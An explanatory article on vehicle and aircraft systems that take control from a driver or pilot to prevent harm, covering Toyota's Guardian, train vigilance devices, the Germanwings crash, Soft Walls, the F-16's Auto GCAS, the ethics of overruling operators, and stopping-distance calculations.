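# AI systems that take control from a human operator and bring a vehicle or machine to a safe state

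## What a takeover system is

A takeover system takes control of a vehicle or machine from its operator when the operator is about to cause harm or can no longer act. It then brings the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain with acceptably low risk, such as parked off the road or landed. Cars, trains, fighter jets and light aircraft carry such systems today. Many are guardian systems, which leave the operator in control and intervene only to prevent harm.

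Toyota's Guardian research project shows the whole takeover sequence. John Leonard, an MIT professor who works with the Toyota Research Institute, described it in an online talk reported in MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*. When the system detects that the driver is not paying attention to the road, it takes control of the car. Once the driver is alert, it offers control back. If the driver has fallen asleep, a dashboard camera detects this from their eyes and the car brings itself to a stop.

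### The four parts

Four parts of the system must work for a takeover to succeed. A *model of the hazard* estimates what surrounds the machine, where everything is heading and how soon harm would follow. A *judgement of the operator* is an estimate of whether the person has seen the danger and can deal with it. A *decision rule* uses those estimates to choose between intervening now and waiting. The *safe action* is what the machine then does, such as braking lightly, swerving or landing.

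MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* describes an early version of Guardian that used radar and other outside sensors to model hazards, and cabin cameras to track the driver's head and gaze. Software combined the two to estimate when the driver needed help. Toyota was then testing only whether the software could identify a hazard and detect whether the driver had noticed it, and planned to add interventions later. Ryan Eustice, who led automated driving at the institute, said that a car about to be hit from the side in an intersection should accelerate out of the way rather than brake.

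A takeover system does not need a computer. Britain's railways have long used a warning system in which magnets on the track indicate whether the next signal is clear. At a caution signal, a horn sounds in the cab, and the emergency brake comes on unless the driver presses a button. The magnets serve as the system's model of the hazard, and the button lets it judge whether the driver is responding. Other train vigilance devices have no hazard model and treat an unresponsive driver as the hazard. In the common German type, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds, or the train makes an emergency stop.

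The release matters because a collapsed body can hold a pedal down. In January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. The dead man's pedal should have braked the train once he stopped working it, but the weight of his legs was enough to keep it in its running position. The device failed to detect that he was incapacitated, so the working brakes were not applied. The train left the track on a curve at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver.

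### Who rescues whom

Toyota has developed Guardian alongside a second project, Chauffeur, which aims at full automation. In Toyota's *Gill A. Pratt Fellow*, Gill Pratt, the institute's chief executive, described Chauffeur's goal as a car that ultimately needs no human oversight or human backup. Both projects use the same underlying technology, but when nothing is wrong,Guardian leaves the driving to the person, while Chauffeur drives the car itself. Pratt also wanted Guardian to run in parallel with automated driving systems, Toyota's own or another company's, as an independent check, in which case it would monitor software instead of a human driver.

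The partial automation already common on the road reverses Guardian's arrangement. The car steers and keeps its distance while the human watches, ready to take over. Eustice described the problem with this at a 2018 conference, as reported in Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. He said that driving by hand gives people enough stimulation to stay engaged, but watching a car drive itself may not, and people soon over-trust it and "mentally zone out". Three months before the conference, an Uber test car with a human backup driver on board had struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

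Guardian has the machine do the monitoring, which is an advantage because a machine doesn't get bored, but the machine must then distinguish a dangerous driver from a merely unusual one. Eustice compared the task to that of a fighter jet's flight controls, which keep the aircraft within a region of stability whatever the pilot does with the stick, but he conceded that it is much harder on the ground. A car's safe region depends on the physics of the car, where the road runs, and what other drivers and pedestrians will do next.

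In most research on automated cars, "takeover" means the human taking control from the machine. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps as perceiving the car's request, working out what is happening on the road and carrying out a manoeuvre. With a guardian system, the machine takes control from the human. Success depends on how quickly a disengaged person can catch up in the first case, and on whether the machine is right to interrupt in the second. A guardian system that offers control back has to get both right, and the driver may have been asleep a minute before taking over.

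Takeover systems don't fit well on the usual scale of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Level 2 the human must monitor the road throughout, at Level 3 the human steps in only when necessary, and at Level 4 the car needs no human driver under specified conditions. Guardian "doesn't really map" onto this scale, Eustice said, because the levels describe how far a system relieves the driver of the task. Guardian leaves all the driving to the human for months, then may take over completely for a few seconds. Huang and colleagues similarly object that the levels define who is in control but not how person and machine should work together as control shifts. They propose three roles instead: an Advisor that only informs, a Co-Pilot that shares control and yields to the driver at any time, and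 a Guardian that overrides the driver in an emergency. In their example, the Guardian takes over when the collision risk exceeds 95 per cent.

### Absent, mistaken, impaired, malicious

An absent operator is asleep, unconscious or dead. There are no meaningful commands to overrule, so the system can take full control at once. The hard parts are confirming that the operator is absent and finding a good place to stop, since perhaps nobody will ever take back control.

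Mistaken operators are awake and competent but have made one error. Leonard's example, which MIT News quotes from an interview with Bloomberg, is a teenager who takes a curve too fast. This group also includes the driver who cannot see debris beyond the car in front. A short correction is enough, and the system should return control quickly because the person will probably drive well afterward. This type of operator is also the most likely to be right when the machine is wrong. For example, a swerve that looks like an error may be an attempt to avoid something the sensors missed.

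An impaired operator (drunk, drugged, exhausted, or in the first minutes of a stroke) keeps giving commands, some of them good. If the system corrects one swerve and then hands back control, the operator is likely to swerve again. The system should therefore keep control until the car has stopped, and it needs grounds for refusing to return control to someone who is awake and asking for it.

A malicious operator intends the harm. A driver who aims a car at a crowd may be alert, steady and watching the road, so monitoring by cabin camera would classify that driver as fit. The system can detect the intention only through its model of the hazard. A warning before the intervention, or an override that lets the operator cancel it, serves other operators well but gives a malicious one a way to defeat the system.

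A machine can rarely distinguish between these four kinds of operator at first. Closed eyes can mean that the operator is dozing or in cardiac arrest, and drifting out of lane is consistent with three of the four.

### From a brief correction to a full stop

Takeover systems differ in how much control they take and for how long. Automatic emergency braking takes relatively little. It applies the brakes, usually for a second or two, while the driver keeps steering. Ground-avoidance systems in fighter jets take full control, but only for the few seconds until the aircraft is climbing away. Guardian, in the form that Leonard described, goes further than emergency braking. It steers as well as brakes, and it keeps control until the driver can resume or the car has stopped. Train vigilance devices always stop the train when they intervene. Emergency landing systems such as Garmin Autoland go furthest.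 Autoland flies a light aircraft to a runway, lands it and brings it to a stop with no help from the pilot.

A system's position on this scale is a poor guide to its technical difficulty. The train device is near the far end but is the simplest, because the rails steer the train and a stationary train is usually safe. A car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop until it has landed.

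### What learned software adds

The railway devices can use fixed rules because the magnets are laid in advance and the driver only has to press a pedal. Road driving provides neither of these signals, so software that learns from data has to recognise the hazard, predict what other road users will do and read the driver's condition from their face. Researchers have also begun to use this software to predict the driver's behaviour and to make the takeover decision itself.

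Toyota's work on intersection crashes is an example of predicting behaviour. Its researchers built several models of how drivers behave from 43,000 real crashes and ordinary crossings, then used them in a system that intervenes in three dangerous types of crossing and turning conflict. According to Autobody News' *Toyota Finds Intersection-ADAS Outperforms Human Drivers in Crash Avoidance*, the system activated in 93 per cent of test cases in which the driver did nothing. This figure reflects missed activations but not false ones, in which the system steps in without need. False activations matter because drivers meet far more harmless intersections than dangerous ones.

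A harder problem is to help without thwarting what the driver is trying to do. DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, took it up in simulated car racing, where a driver may want either to overtake or to stay behind, and a wrong guess makes the help harmful. Their assistant learns by trial and error from a reward with three components:

- It loses reward for collisions and for leaving the track, and gains reward for reaching the finish.
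- It pays a penalty of −‖a‖ at every moment, where a is the correction it adds to the driver's steering and throttle. Larger corrections cost more, and doing nothing costs nothing.
- It gains reward for actions that an expert driver with the same goal would value, after it has inferred the goal from the driver's behaviour.

The penalty implements the guardian principle that the assistant should intervene only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of interfering. To imitate imperfect people, DeCastro and colleagues trained artificial drivers and froze them at various stages of competence. These drivers did better with the assistant than they did alone or with several other methods of assistance. However, the tests included no human drivers, and the opposing cars replayed recorded movements and could not react.

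In that design the car always blends the two sets of commands. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) uses a switch instead. A learned function estimates the value of the human's action and of the software copilot's, without information about where the human wants to go, and the machine carries out one or the other.

Takeover systems that use a trained network to estimate a driver's intention are harder to understand than those that follow fixed rules. Anyone can read the rule "no release within 30 seconds, so brake" and work out when it will fail, but engineers have to test a network to find out when its estimates will be wrong.

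### What Toyota has shown

Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur Autonomous Vehicle* describes the two scenarios in Guardian's first public demonstration, which took place on a closed course. In one, a driver closes his eyes as the car nears a curve and fails to steer, so the system steers to keep the car in its lane. In the other, the vehicle in front swerves, revealing debris, and the system steers around it and keeps control until the driver can take over. The test car had a second set of controls on the passenger side so that the researchers could test ways of passing control back and forth.

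In January 2019 Toyota Research Institute presented a re-enactment of a three-car crash on a California interstate. One of its own cars had been involved, driven manually with the automation switched off, and nobody was hurt. Engineers turned the recordings into a simulation and then staged the scene on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle. Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the encroaching cars. This illustrates well why braking alone is not enough, but it is only one crash, replayed by people who knew what was coming. The institute also announced "blended envelope control", in which the person and the machine act together all the time instead of handing control back and forth. This differs considerably from Leonard's account of a system that drives the car for you, and Toyota has used the name Guardian for both.

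Later work has focused on the skills a rescue would need. At a California racetrack, Toyota Research Institute (2023) showed reporters a Supra that drifted by itself and a Lexus that avoided obstacles at high speed, as groundwork for helping drivers through sudden obstacles and black ice. Visitors also tried an AI driving coach. The institute still works on coaching and shared control, and in 2026 its vice president Avinash Balachandran still argued for assisting drivers rather than replacing them (MOVEMNT, *Human centred AI and the importance of a user led autonomous*, 2026).

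Guardian does not appear to have reached production by late 2026, and Toyota's *Automated Driving* still lists it as in development. The roadmap Toyota announced on 27 August 2026 gives dates for other systems. According to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*, it includes "Level 2++" assistance in private cars from 2028, with hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, and Level 4 commercial vehicles by 2030. The 2028 system is partial automation, which Eustice had criticised eight years before for the vigilance it demands of people. It does keep something of the guardian idea, as guardrails will constrain the AI that does the driving, according to Loupia (2026) in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*.

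## Deciding when a machine may overrule a person

Designers need a good reason to let a machine overrule its operator. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may endanger others. After a co-pilot deliberately crashed Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015, the French national council of doctors described when a doctor may break confidentiality. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's air accident investigators, the risk of harm to others must be serious and imminent, and the doctor must have tried every other way to prevent it. French criminal law also requires the response to be proportionate to the threat.

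Adapted to machines, this test suggests six conditions for a justified takeover:

- The harm is grave.
- The harm is close.
- The operator cannot or will not prevent it.
- The machine is likely to do better than the operator.
- No milder step would be enough.
- Some person or organisation answers for the result.

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) offer a way to decide which harms are serious enough to consider a takeover. They distinguish a person's values, which a machine should serve as well as it can, from critical needs, which it must protect at all times because the damage could be unacceptable and often irreparable. A system that follows this distinction would step in to prevent a broken neck, but not a late arrival or a scraped wheel. The severity of a possible harm cannot justify a takeover by itself, since a driver at motorway speed could always kill someone with one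 bad steering movement.

The closeness of a harm matters because waiting gives the operator time to act and the machine time to gather evidence. Designers should measure closeness by the time left until nobody can prevent the harm, rather than the time left until impact. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a car approaching stopped traffic. Accelerating would not cause a collision at once, but a few moments later no amount of braking could prevent one. For a loaded lorry on a steep hill, that point may come well before the crash. Designers also have to define closeness precisely. When BEA surveyed doctors, it found that without a formal definition of "imminent danger" they reported nothing until the threat was unmistakable, partly because they feared lawsuits.

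The condition about the operator has to cover both inability and refusal to act. The system does not need to intervene when a driver has seen the stopped traffic and is braking hard, but it may need to when a driver has seen the traffic and is able to stop but does not intend to.

Whether the machine would do better than the operator depends on the particular operator and situation. A system that outperforms the average driver may still do worse than a rally driver correcting a skid. The comparison also has to include any harm from the takeover itself, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking.

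Steps milder than taking control include a warning, a stiffer pedal and partial braking. The machine need not try each step in turn, because giving a warning first may leave too little time to brake.

Accountability differs from the other conditions because it applies to the whole system rather than to a single takeover. A driver whose heart is failing is better off in a car that stops itself, regardless of who is accountable for its software. But drivers usually cannot refuse an intervention while it is happening, so a company should not sell such a system unless drivers can get an explanation and a remedy afterwards. Huang and colleagues want an AI in their Guardian role to explain its action once the danger has passed, which helps but does not settle who must compensate people for a mistake.

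### Easy and hard cases

An unconscious driver is the easy case because the driver is making no decisions to overrule, and almost anyone would want the car to stop. Even a clumsy automatic stop is likely to be better than letting the car continue with no one driving.

A mistaken driver has a will, and the takeover serves it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, Leonard's teenager, taking a curve too fast, does not want to leave the road. The condition in doubt here is that the machine would do better than the driver.

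Impaired drivers also want to arrive safely, but they judge badly whether they can. When a hazard is close, the case for a takeover is much the same as for a mistaken driver. It is harder to say whether the machine should act while the road is still clear, on the grounds that danger will probably arise later. Technology that stops drunk drivers from setting off acts this early, which relaxes the requirement that a hazard be close.

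When a system takes control from a malicious driver, it stops the driver from doing something they have firmly decided to do. Hardly anyone would object, because that intention counts for nothing against the lives of the people in the car's path. The practical difficulty is that a malicious driver can also use any override provided for other drivers.

The hard case is a competent person who risks only himself. Suppose a sober, skilled driver, alone on a private mountain road, takes the bends so fast that misjudging one would kill him. The potential harm is serious and imminent, he has ignored the warnings, and automatic braking would improve his chances of survival. If the manufacturer is accountable for the system, all six conditions hold. Many people would still say that the car should not intervene, so the conditions must omit a relevant factor, namely who would suffer the harm.

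### Paternalism and the protection of others

Paternalism is interference with someone's choice for that person's own good. Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. On his view, a car may stop a driver from hitting a cyclist whether or not the driver agrees, but it needs a further reason to stop him from hurting only himself. One such reason is that he is unaware of the danger, like the man in Mill's example who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Another is that he agreed in advance by choosing to switch the system on. If he understands the risk and wants to take it, Mill would allow only a warning.

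A system can protect its operator without being paternalistic in this sense. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 fighters. Violent manoeuvres can make a pilot black out or lose orientation, and an automatic pull-up then does what the pilot would have wanted.

Few drivers on public roads risk only themselves, because passengers, oncoming traffic and rescue crews share the danger. Designers can therefore usually justify a takeover as protecting others. Who is at risk still matters when they decide whether the driver may cancel it. A car could reasonably let a determined driver override an intervention that protects only him, but refuse when other people are in danger. It would have to detect whether anyone else is at risk, and counting the people in the cabin is much easier than ruling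 out a pedestrian around the next bend.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 carrying 150 people from Barcelona to Düsseldorf was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value the aircraft accepts. The aircraft descended for just over ten minutes and crashed in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, had planned to kill himself.

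The aircraft's computers held much of the evidence, including the selected altitude, the actual altitude and the target speed, which the co-pilot raised to the maximum of 350 knots. The aircraft also transmitted the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. Civil controllers called eleven times without an answer, while people outside the cockpit knocked and then struck the door violently. A ground-proximity alarm sounded 25 seconds before impact, but it could only warn, and the autopilot stayed engaged until the crash.

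The simplest safeguard would have been an autopilot that rejects any target altitude below the mountains ahead. It would have blocked the co-pilot's instruction, and perhaps those of the captain who, alone in the cockpit, used the autopilot in a similar way in the 2013 LAM crash in Namibia. But a pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and fly down by hand, as a Royal Air Maroc captain did in 1994. To prevent that, the flight controls themselves would have to reject such commands, and the cockpit could have no switch to turn this protection off.

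The system would also need a way to determine when to act. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit, during a descent that controllers had ordered. BEA thought this might have been a rehearsal. Software that checked only the aircraft's path would have detected nothing wrong, because the aircraft was descending as instructed. An alarm based on the selected altitude might have gone off, but it would have had to allow for innocent slips with the altitude knob.

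A refusal would have given the captain more time to get into the cockpit, but it would not have landed the aircraft. With the co-pilot still behind a locked door, reaching a safe state might have required an automatic landing.

The cockpit door already had a takeover rule. If someone in the cabin entered an emergency code and the pilots did not respond for 15 seconds, the door unlocked for five seconds. This worked well when the pilots were unconscious. A conscious pilot could refuse by moving a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do this repeatedly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators wanted doors that would keep attackers out, and they did not fully consider a threat from inside the cockpit.

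After the crash, regulators relied on people and medical checks instead of giving the aircraft more authority. Within three days the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. Its task force later called for psychological evaluation of new airline pilots, random drug and alcohol tests, and support programmes. BEA made eleven recommendations, on matters such as medical follow-up, confidentiality and the cost to a pilot of losing a licence. None concerned the flight controls, and BEA left door design alone because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat. It saw some benefit in the two-person rule but noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them.

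The best argument for building an automatic refusal into the aircraft is that it would not depend on a diagnosis. Aviation medicine accepts a 1 per cent risk of a pilot's incapacitation because the other pilot can take over. That safeguard can fail when a pilot means harm, so BEA suggested a limit a hundred times lower for disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, but conceded that doctors might be unable to meet it.

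### Soft Walls and the uninterruptible autopilot

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a refusal of this kind after the attacks of 11 September. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) describes his system, Soft Walls. The aircraft carries a map of no-fly zones around places such as Lower Manhattan and nuclear power stations, and tracks its position by GPS and gyroscopes. The pilot flies as usual until the aircraft nears a zone, when the computers that already process the pilot's commands begin to steer it away. The pilot feels a push and can resist it, but the push grows until the aircraft cannot go further in that direction.

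Soft Walls has no off switch because a hijacker could use it. In his white paper, Lee also advised against an override from the ground, because attackers might compromise the radio link or the person with authority to use it. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing's research unit, Phantom Works, worked on the idea with the university.

Boeing also patented a more drastic design, an autopilot that nobody on board can disengage once it engages. *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, a patent application by Cameron, Krothapalli and colleagues with a priority date of February 2003, describes its use when the security of the on-board controls is in danger. The design either disconnects those controls or supplies the autopilot with power that people on board cannot cut off. According to FlightGlobal, pilots, on-board sensors or government agencies using a radio or satellite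 link could activate the autopilot, and the aircraft would then return to a predetermined landing place.

Soft Walls would have helped flight 9525 only if the system's map had treated the mountains as a forbidden zone. Boeing's autopilot could have landed the aircraft if someone had activated it in time, but remote activation adds a new danger. Salon pointed out, about plans to fly hijacked airliners from the ground, that the conspirators may be on the ground or hackers may break into the link.

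Pilots objected strongly to Soft Walls. One airline pilot told Salon that he could accept an aircraft that prevents a stall, but not one "that takes navigation into its own hands". The distinction is sound, because an airliner's pilot almost never has a reason to stall it but might have to turn towards a city in an emergency. In an online discussion among pilots, *Soft Walls. or Who's flying the airplane?*, one participant said he would enter restricted airspace to escape a microburst, a violent downdraught. He cited the US regulation that lets a captain break any rule in an emergency. Lee himself acknowledged that the system might send more fuel to a burning engine to avoid a restricted zone.

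Lee replied that no emergency is serious enough to justify landing on Fifth Avenue and that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. His project's FAQ added that pilots should prefer restricted control to being shot down. The Fifth Avenue argument is convincing for the most crowded places but weakens as the zones spread. Salon predicted that towns would lobby for protection until only poor neighbourhoods were left for emergency landings.

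In *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism* (Richard, 2003), Duane Woerth, president of the Airline Pilots Association, said that aviation assumes every component will one day fail at the worst moment, so crews must be able to overcome the failure. Lee answered that human beings are less reliable than computers. That may be true on average, but it does not address Woerth's concern, which was what the crew can still do once the computer has failed. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed how deadly such a failure can be.

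The number of flights makes this objection stronger. A security consultant told Salon that the United States had 35,000 flights a day, or nearly 13 million a year. A system that wrongly intervened on one flight in a million would do so about 13 times a year in the United States alone. BEA searched international records from 1980 onwards and found 12 cases in which a crash was or may have been deliberate, or a crew member was seriously mentally disturbed. Its list excludes terrorism and is probably incomplete, and many wrong interventions would be harmless. Still, a system without an override would have to be extremely reliable to prevent more deaths than it caused.

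Engineers have since shown that software can hold an aircraft within limits against the pilot's commands. Singletary and colleagues tested their system on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. As the jet neared a limit, the software blended a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, in a proportion that could rise from 0 to 100%. It kept the jet within its limits on altitude, g-force and position even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them, and otherwise left the handling unchanged. The tests covered hostile use of the flight controls, but an attacker might also jam GPS or, as one pilot in the online discussion suggested, pull the circuit breakers.

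### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules start from personal autonomy, meaning that people are free to act and responsible for what they do. Under them, regulation should balance the greatest personal freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others, and regulators should license an automated system only if it promises less harm than human driving.

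The commission said that automatic collision prevention may be ethically required where it could reduce harm, but it found a legal duty to use fully automated transport questionable if this would mean "submission to technological imperatives". A guardian system is closer to collision prevention than to fully automated transport, because the person goes on driving.

The commission held that software cannot replace the judgement of a morally responsible driver in a true dilemma, such as one life against another. A programmer has to decide in advance and cannot weigh the special circumstances of the case, as a court can afterwards. The commission was writing mainly about Levels 4 and 5, where the machine is already driving. Applied to guardian systems, its reasoning favours takeovers that reduce the danger to everyone, such as braking on an empty road, over swerves that endanger one person to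 spare another.

### When the operator knows more than the machine

A driver fleeing a wildfire might find a barrier across the road and accelerate to break through it. The car has no information about the fire. Its sensors would detect a solid obstacle and a driver who is not braking, so it would stop in the path of the fire, blocking the one action that would save her. This is the most serious objection to takeover systems because the car would endanger her without malfunctioning.

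Designers have to choose one policy for everyone who drives at a barrier. Most of those drivers are probably distracted, asleep or mistaken about the road, so automatic braking may save many more people than it traps. This is a better defense of automatic braking than relying on better sensors, which would help drivers escaping a fire but might not help those escaping a flood or an armed attacker.

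The policy can also allow for a driver who has information the car lacks. For example, the car could warn her and then give way if she holds the accelerator to the floor. This is easy for a driver who has decided to break through a barrier, and a sleeping driver is unlikely to do it in response to a warning. Drunk and malicious drivers could do it too, so the car should not give way when hardly any information it lacks could justify the action. A fire can justify breaking a barrier, but it is hard to think of anything that would justify driving into a crowd at speed. In cases between these, designers still have to decide how probable the harm must be before the car overrules the driver.

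### Human control of machines

Takeover seems to contradict the principle that humans should control machines. In the usual model, supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches the machine and intervenes when something goes wrong. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) discusses a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At the top level, the computer decides whether to do the job, does all of it, and chooses whether to tell the human. A car that overrules its driver is near that level for a few seconds.

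Besides the driver, the people a car might hit have a claim to control it, as do the legislators who act for them. Tsamados and colleagues use a framework that separates control before, during and after a system's deployment. During a takeover the operator loses control, but other people set the machine's limits beforehand and can change or withdraw the system afterwards. Keeping a person in charge throughout would not guarantee control. After the US Patriot missile system fired on friendly forces, the army acknowledged that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

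Tsamados and colleagues conclude that control should come from people and machines working together rather than from human supervision alone. They write about defence and large general-purpose AI models, so their conclusion supports takeover in vehicles only by analogy.

This defence of takeover works best when people have chosen limits that others can inspect. Someone set the altitude floor for the F-16 tests, and a pilot can find out what it is. A trained network that infers from a driver's face and steering whether she is fit to drive applies a limit that nobody wrote down. The German commission wanted it to be clear at all times who is in control, and wanted each handover recorded. Such a record would show when the car took over from the driver, but the car's makers might still be unable to explain why.

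## Finding the last moment at which a takeover can work

A driver who approaches a stopped lorry without braking may not have seen it, or may habitually brake late. For several seconds, both kinds of driver behave the same way. Taking over early will interrupt a driver who was about to brake, but waiting until the difference is clear may leave the car too little distance to avoid a collision if the driver hasn't seen the lorry. Designers therefore try to calculate the last moment at which the car's own manoeuvre would still work, and to intervene as close to that moment as they consider safe.

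### Time to collision and the last safe moment

Time to collision is the time until a crash if nothing changes. It is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 90 metres away has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The time left to prevent the crash is shorter, and depends on how well the car can brake and steer.

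The last safe moment is the latest time at which a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, still prevents the harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives this limit for a car heading straight at a wall. It amounts to v² = 2ad, where v is the speed, a is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce and d is the distance to the wall. A car going faster than this at distance d will hit the wall.

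### Braking and steering

Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. From 30 m/s it stops in v²/2a = 900/16, or 56 metres. With the lorry 90 metres away, the system can wait another 34 metres, or 1.1 seconds, before braking fully.

Steering around the lorry takes less room than braking. Suppose the car must move 2 metres sideways to clear the lorry, and its tyres can provide 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. It speeds up sideways over the first metre and slows down sideways over the second, so that it ends parallel to the lane. Each half takes √(2 × 1/6) = 0.58 seconds. The whole swerve takes 1.15 seconds, during which the car travels 35 metres. The system can therefore wait 0.7 seconds longer to swerve than to brake.

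Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but steering distance grows in proportion to it. The two are equal near 18.5 m/s (67 km/h). Above that speed, steering is still possible after it is too late to brake; below it, the reverse is true.

If a wet road halves both accelerations, braking takes 112 metres and steering takes 49. The braking distance doubles but the steering distance grows by only about 40 per cent, so the speed at which the two distances are equal falls to 13 m/s.

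Suppose the system needs 0.3 seconds to confirm that the lorry is there and brake or steer, while a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice it and react. At 30 m/s, the delay adds 9 metres to the distance the system needs and 45 metres to the distance the driver needs.

| Distance needed at 30 m/s | Dry, braking | Dry, steering | Wet, braking | Wet, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre alone | 56 m | 35 m | 112 m | 49 m |
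| With system delay of 0.3 s | 65 m | 44 m | 121 m | 58 m |
| With driver reaction of 1.5 s | 101 m | 80 m | 157 m | 94 m |

On the dry road, a driver who first notices the lorry at 90 metres is too late to stop, but the system can start braking at 65 metres and still stop in time. This is the best argument for automatic braking. But a driver who intends to steer around the lorry need not act until 35 metres, so a system that brakes at 65 metres interrupts that driver a second before the swerve has to begin. If the system instead waits until the driver can no longer steer clear, the car will still hit the lorry at about 19 m/s, even under full braking.

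The conflict disappears at low speed. At 10 m/s, the driver needs 12 metres to steer clear, while the system needs 9 to stop the car, including its delay. The system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still prevent the crash.

In practice, the last safe moment comes earlier than the table suggests. The figures are for a flat road and a stationary lorry with an empty space beside it. Braking and steering forces reach full strength at once, and the sideways force reverses instantly halfway through the swerve. The car also keeps a constant speed while it steers, but a real driver would probably brake as well, leaving the tyres less grip for steering. A swerve at 6 m/s² could also end in a skid.

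### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) makes a similar calculation as the jet approaches the ground. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had earlier put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in 2014 and was still expanding and upgrading it in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

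Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, and in flight GPS and inertial navigation locate the jet on it. The software scans the part of the map that the jet could reach. According to Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, it then sorts the terrain points by their distance from the aircraft and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. The result is a single line, like a side view of the hills ahead. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side of the scanned area as if it were straight ahead.

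At the same time, the software predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. This path includes a short delay while the jet continues as before, the recovery manoeuvre, and the climb that follows. The prediction accounts for the jet's mass, configuration and available thrust. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of 1998 test flights by the US and Swedish air forces, the version they tested also tracked fuel burn and the weight and drag of the weapons.

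The software adds a safety buffer to the terrain line and checks whether the predicted recovery path would clear it. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the buffer. The recovery begins when the path touches the buffer, because a later recovery would cut into it. The pilot can choose a normal buffer or, for low flying, a smaller one that gives less protection.

This trigger depends only on whether the software's own recovery would still work, so the software doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or just bold. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general rule. Before carrying out a command, the software predicts the state the machine would be in a moment later and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It carries out the command if the manoeuvre would still end safely, and otherwise starts the manoeuvre.

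The F-16 always recovers by rolling until its wings are level, then pulling up at 5 g. Engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their own training, though a path tailored to each mountain might sometimes work better. The manoeuvre is also violent. The 1998 version rolled at 180 degrees a second, and Mark Skoog, who directed its tests, said there was "no reason to be delicate" about it. A faster roll allows the recovery to start later.

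The system releases control as soon as it calculates that the jet will clear the terrain. In the 1998 version, a voice then told the pilot, "You got it!"

The designers measured closeness to the ground in time rather than height. In May 2016 an F-16 with an unconscious student pilot fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. At that rate, a one-second delay brings the aircraft about 900 feet closer to the ground, compared with 30 feet in a gentle descent. Any fixed trigger height would therefore be too low for the steep dive or needlessly high for the gentle descent.

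### What counts as a nuisance

The engineers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Shapiro gives the Air Force's wording in *Point of Recovery*. To do no harm, the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. To avoid impeding pilots, it must let them fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

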